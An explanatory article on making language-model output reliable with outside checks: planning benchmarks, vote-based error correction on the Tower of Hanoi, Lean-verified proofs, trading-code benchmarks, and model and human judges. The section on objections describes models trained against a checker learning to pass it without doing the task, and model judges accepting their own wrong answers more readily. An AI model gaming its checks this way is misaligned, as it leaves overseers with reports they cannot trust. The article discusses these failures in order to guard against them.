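Without any outside check, newer models plan far better than older ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated to include a 2026 model) tested models on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. With every name replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still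 solved 231.

These results overturn the claim that language models can't plan, at least for puzzles like these. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 tasks, almost a third. Corrêa and colleagues used a program to identify the valid plans, and a user would need such a program too. The conventional planners also typically finish within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

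A checker can also make a cheap model competitive. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini, with up to 50 attempts and an outside checker, reached 97% on one task for $2.48, outperforming a more expensive reasoning model.

### A million moves without an error

Dividing a task finely enough can make a model reliable even without an outside checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In the earlier experiments, models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues' system, called MAKER, handles each move separately:

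1. The model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than about 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. The system keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. The position in that answer becomes the input for the next move.

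Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers to a move are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of making all s moves correctly is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Lead required | One answer in 1,000 is wrong | One answer in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
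| 1 vote (no real vote) | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% | almost 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | more than 99.9% | 99% |

A small increase in the lead therefore has an enormous effect. The system solved the puzzle without an error, and its error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, made mistakes earlier in larger puzzles when it wrote out whole solutions. In MAKER, each call contains only one position, so the model doesn't have to handle a long record of its own moves.

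Voting depends on the errors being largely independent. GPT-4.1-mini, asked about the same 10,000 moves twice, got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting didn't help GPT-4 with graph colouring. The most common of its 15 answers was correct for 14% of the graphs, compared with 16% for a single answer.

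The Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case because its rules never change, the position contains everything the model needs, and the strategy allows only one correct next move. The researchers supplied this strategy, so the model didn't have to discover it. They also knew every correct answer, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the lead before they paid for a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a very long procedure.

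Keeping an order book up to date has most of the same properties, and ordinary code can do that too. Forecasting what traders will do next lacks most of them. There may be no single correct answer, and a vote would show only which forecast the model makes most often.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Outside checks have succeeded most clearly in mathematics. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model writes a formal statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, a mathematician can rely on it without deciding whether its author understood it.

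On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced new mathematical results from an unreleased model and published Lean versions of many of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the release contained 722 manuscripts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

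Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, which a human referee might miss. For the results without a Lean version, specialists have to check the whole argument, which can take months or years for a major result. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these proofs may contain errors. The mathematicians who advised it on the release have not endorsed the findings.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement may differ from the intended one. Lean's natural numbers, for instance, have no negative values, so subtracting 150 from 100 gives 0. Suppose someone represents a fund's holding as a natural number and proves that it can never fall below zero. The proof is valid, but a fund that holds 100 shares and sells 150 owes 50 shares. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, since they can be used to prove any conclusion.

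Someone who understands what the theorem was supposed to establish therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important.

### Trading programs and a reference

Trading code can be tested in a similar way. In Market-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues had 13 models write backtests and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each model had five rounds per strategy, with different data or settings, and up to three attempts per round. The researchers kept the attempt closest to the reference. If none of the programs ran, they gave the model the error it would have had by repeating the starting figures throughout.

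| Strategy | Rounds with a working program (average of 5) | Error of the best model | Error with no backtest | Models that did better than no backtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell Microsoft at set times | 4.1 | 15 | 153 | 5 of 13 |
| Trade Coca-Cola against Pepsi | 3.5 | 52 | 133 | 3 of 13 |
| Offset the risk of Microsoft options | 3.4 | 1,370 | 21,346 | 8 of 13 |

On the first two strategies, most models had a larger average error than if they had written no program. GPT-5.2's programs ran in all 15 rounds, but its average error on the first and easiest strategy was 1,546, ten times the error with no backtest. These averages are sensitive to a few large mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex-Max had an average error of 845 on the same strategy, but only 0.002 in its best round.

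Choosing the closest of three attempts also makes the models look better than they would in practice, because the choice requires the reference program. An investor who had a correct program wouldn't need the model's version. An investor without one can still work out a few small cases by hand. In the starting order book, 100 shares are on offer at $10.02 and 200 at $10.03. If a strategy buys 100 shares twice, the second purchase should cost $10.03 a share unless new orders arrive. Every Market-Bench task required programs to keep track of which offers had been used up, and a program that fills both purchases at $10.02 has failed to do so.

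*QuantCode-Bench* (2026) requires a trading program to be valid code, run, make at least one trade and follow the strategy in the description. A program can meet the first three requirements with a different strategy from the one described. Market-Bench covers only three strategies, so its ranking of the models may not hold for others. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' BacktestBench has 18,246 questions.

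These tests measure how well models write code. Researchers could test whether a model is more useful as a reader of documents or as a trader by giving it the same company statements under two procedures, one in which the model decides whether to sell and one in which it extracts the figures and a fixed rule decides. They could then compare the returns and how often each procedure traded on a misread figure.

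The live test on Spanish shares provides only partial evidence. It compared a simple question with detailed instructions, but the models scored the companies in both cases.

### Objections to narrow, checked tasks

A system that passes every check may still fail to do what its owner wanted. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) tests the LLM-Modulo design on scheduling, and the design guarantees only that the critics accept every schedule the system returns. In the revenue example, every check passed even though the company had sold a division. Developers can reduce this risk by inspecting the written specification and adding a check after each failure, although the added checks cover only failures that somebody noticed. A model that decides alone also depends on some interpretation of the goal, and that interpretation is harder to inspect than a written specification.

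Where code can't check an answer, developers often use a language model as the judge. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

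One possible explanation, from *When Verification Fails* (2026), is that models tend to check the most prominent requirement and neglect the rest. A judge might confirm that $940m appears in a company's statement but miss that the figure is for another year. Using a different model as the judge avoids a model's extra leniency towards its own errors, but both models can still misread the same sentence. Asking the judge a separate, specific question about each requirement should help more, and code should do the check wherever it can.

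People can also approve answers too readily, especially when almost everything they review is correct. A fund can measure this by mixing documents with known errors into the reviewers' work. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true detection rate is probably between about 36% and 81%, so their approval is weak protection. The fund could also ask reviewers to find the figure themselves before they see the model's answer, which is slower but prevents them from simply agreeing with it.

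A model rewarded during training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that only formal fields such as proofs, running programs and games have checkers that withstand this, and that human raters and model judges fail when models are trained against them hard enough. It cites an experiment in which training against a fixed scoring model kept raising the score, while the real quality of the answers rose at first and then fell.

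An imperfect checker loses much of its value even when developers use it only to choose among answers. If its scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the average gain from picking the highest-scoring of N answers is

gain = ρ × E[maxₙ]

where E[maxₙ] is the gain from picking the answer that is really best. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 answers, the checker therefore achieves half the possible gain. If quality follows a bell curve, a perfect checker would achieve as much with about 18 answers. Developers can protect themselves by keeping a second check that they never use for training or for choosing answers. If more answers pass the first check but no more pass the second, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first without getting better at the task.

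Restricting a strong model to narrow tasks also leaves some of its ability unused, and the loss grows as models improve. Asking the model to list anything that changes what a forecast covers recovers only part of this ability, because a developer had to think of that question. The fund could also let the model stop a trade for any reason, but never start one. If the fund records every objection and what happened afterwards, it can learn whether to give the model's broader judgment more influence.

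### Where understanding still matters

Somebody still has to choose what the system measures. The revenue rule uses the midpoint of a company's forecast, but a fund could instead use the lower end, the expected profit or the change since analysts last updated their estimates. Code can calculate each correctly, but which one matters for the share price depends on how the business makes money and what investors already expect.

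Proposing causes also requires an understanding of the market. Suppose that shares have tended to keep falling for a week after a forecast cut. Investors may be slow to take in the news, in which case the price should stay low after the week. Or funds with automatic rules may be selling at the same time, and if that pushes the price below what the company is worth, the price should recover. A language model can easily suggest both explanations, but the fund can test them on new data only if the model or an analyst works out how the price should move under each.

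Conditions can also change without any check failing. Suppose companies notice that funds sell after forecast cuts of 3% or more, and begin to announce a cut of about 4% as two cuts of 2%, a month apart. Every figure, quotation and period is still correct, but the rule no longer triggers a sale. This is an instance of Lucas's criticism, since the companies have changed their behaviour in response to the rule. A count of forecast cuts by size would reveal the change, if somebody had anticipated this response and kept one.
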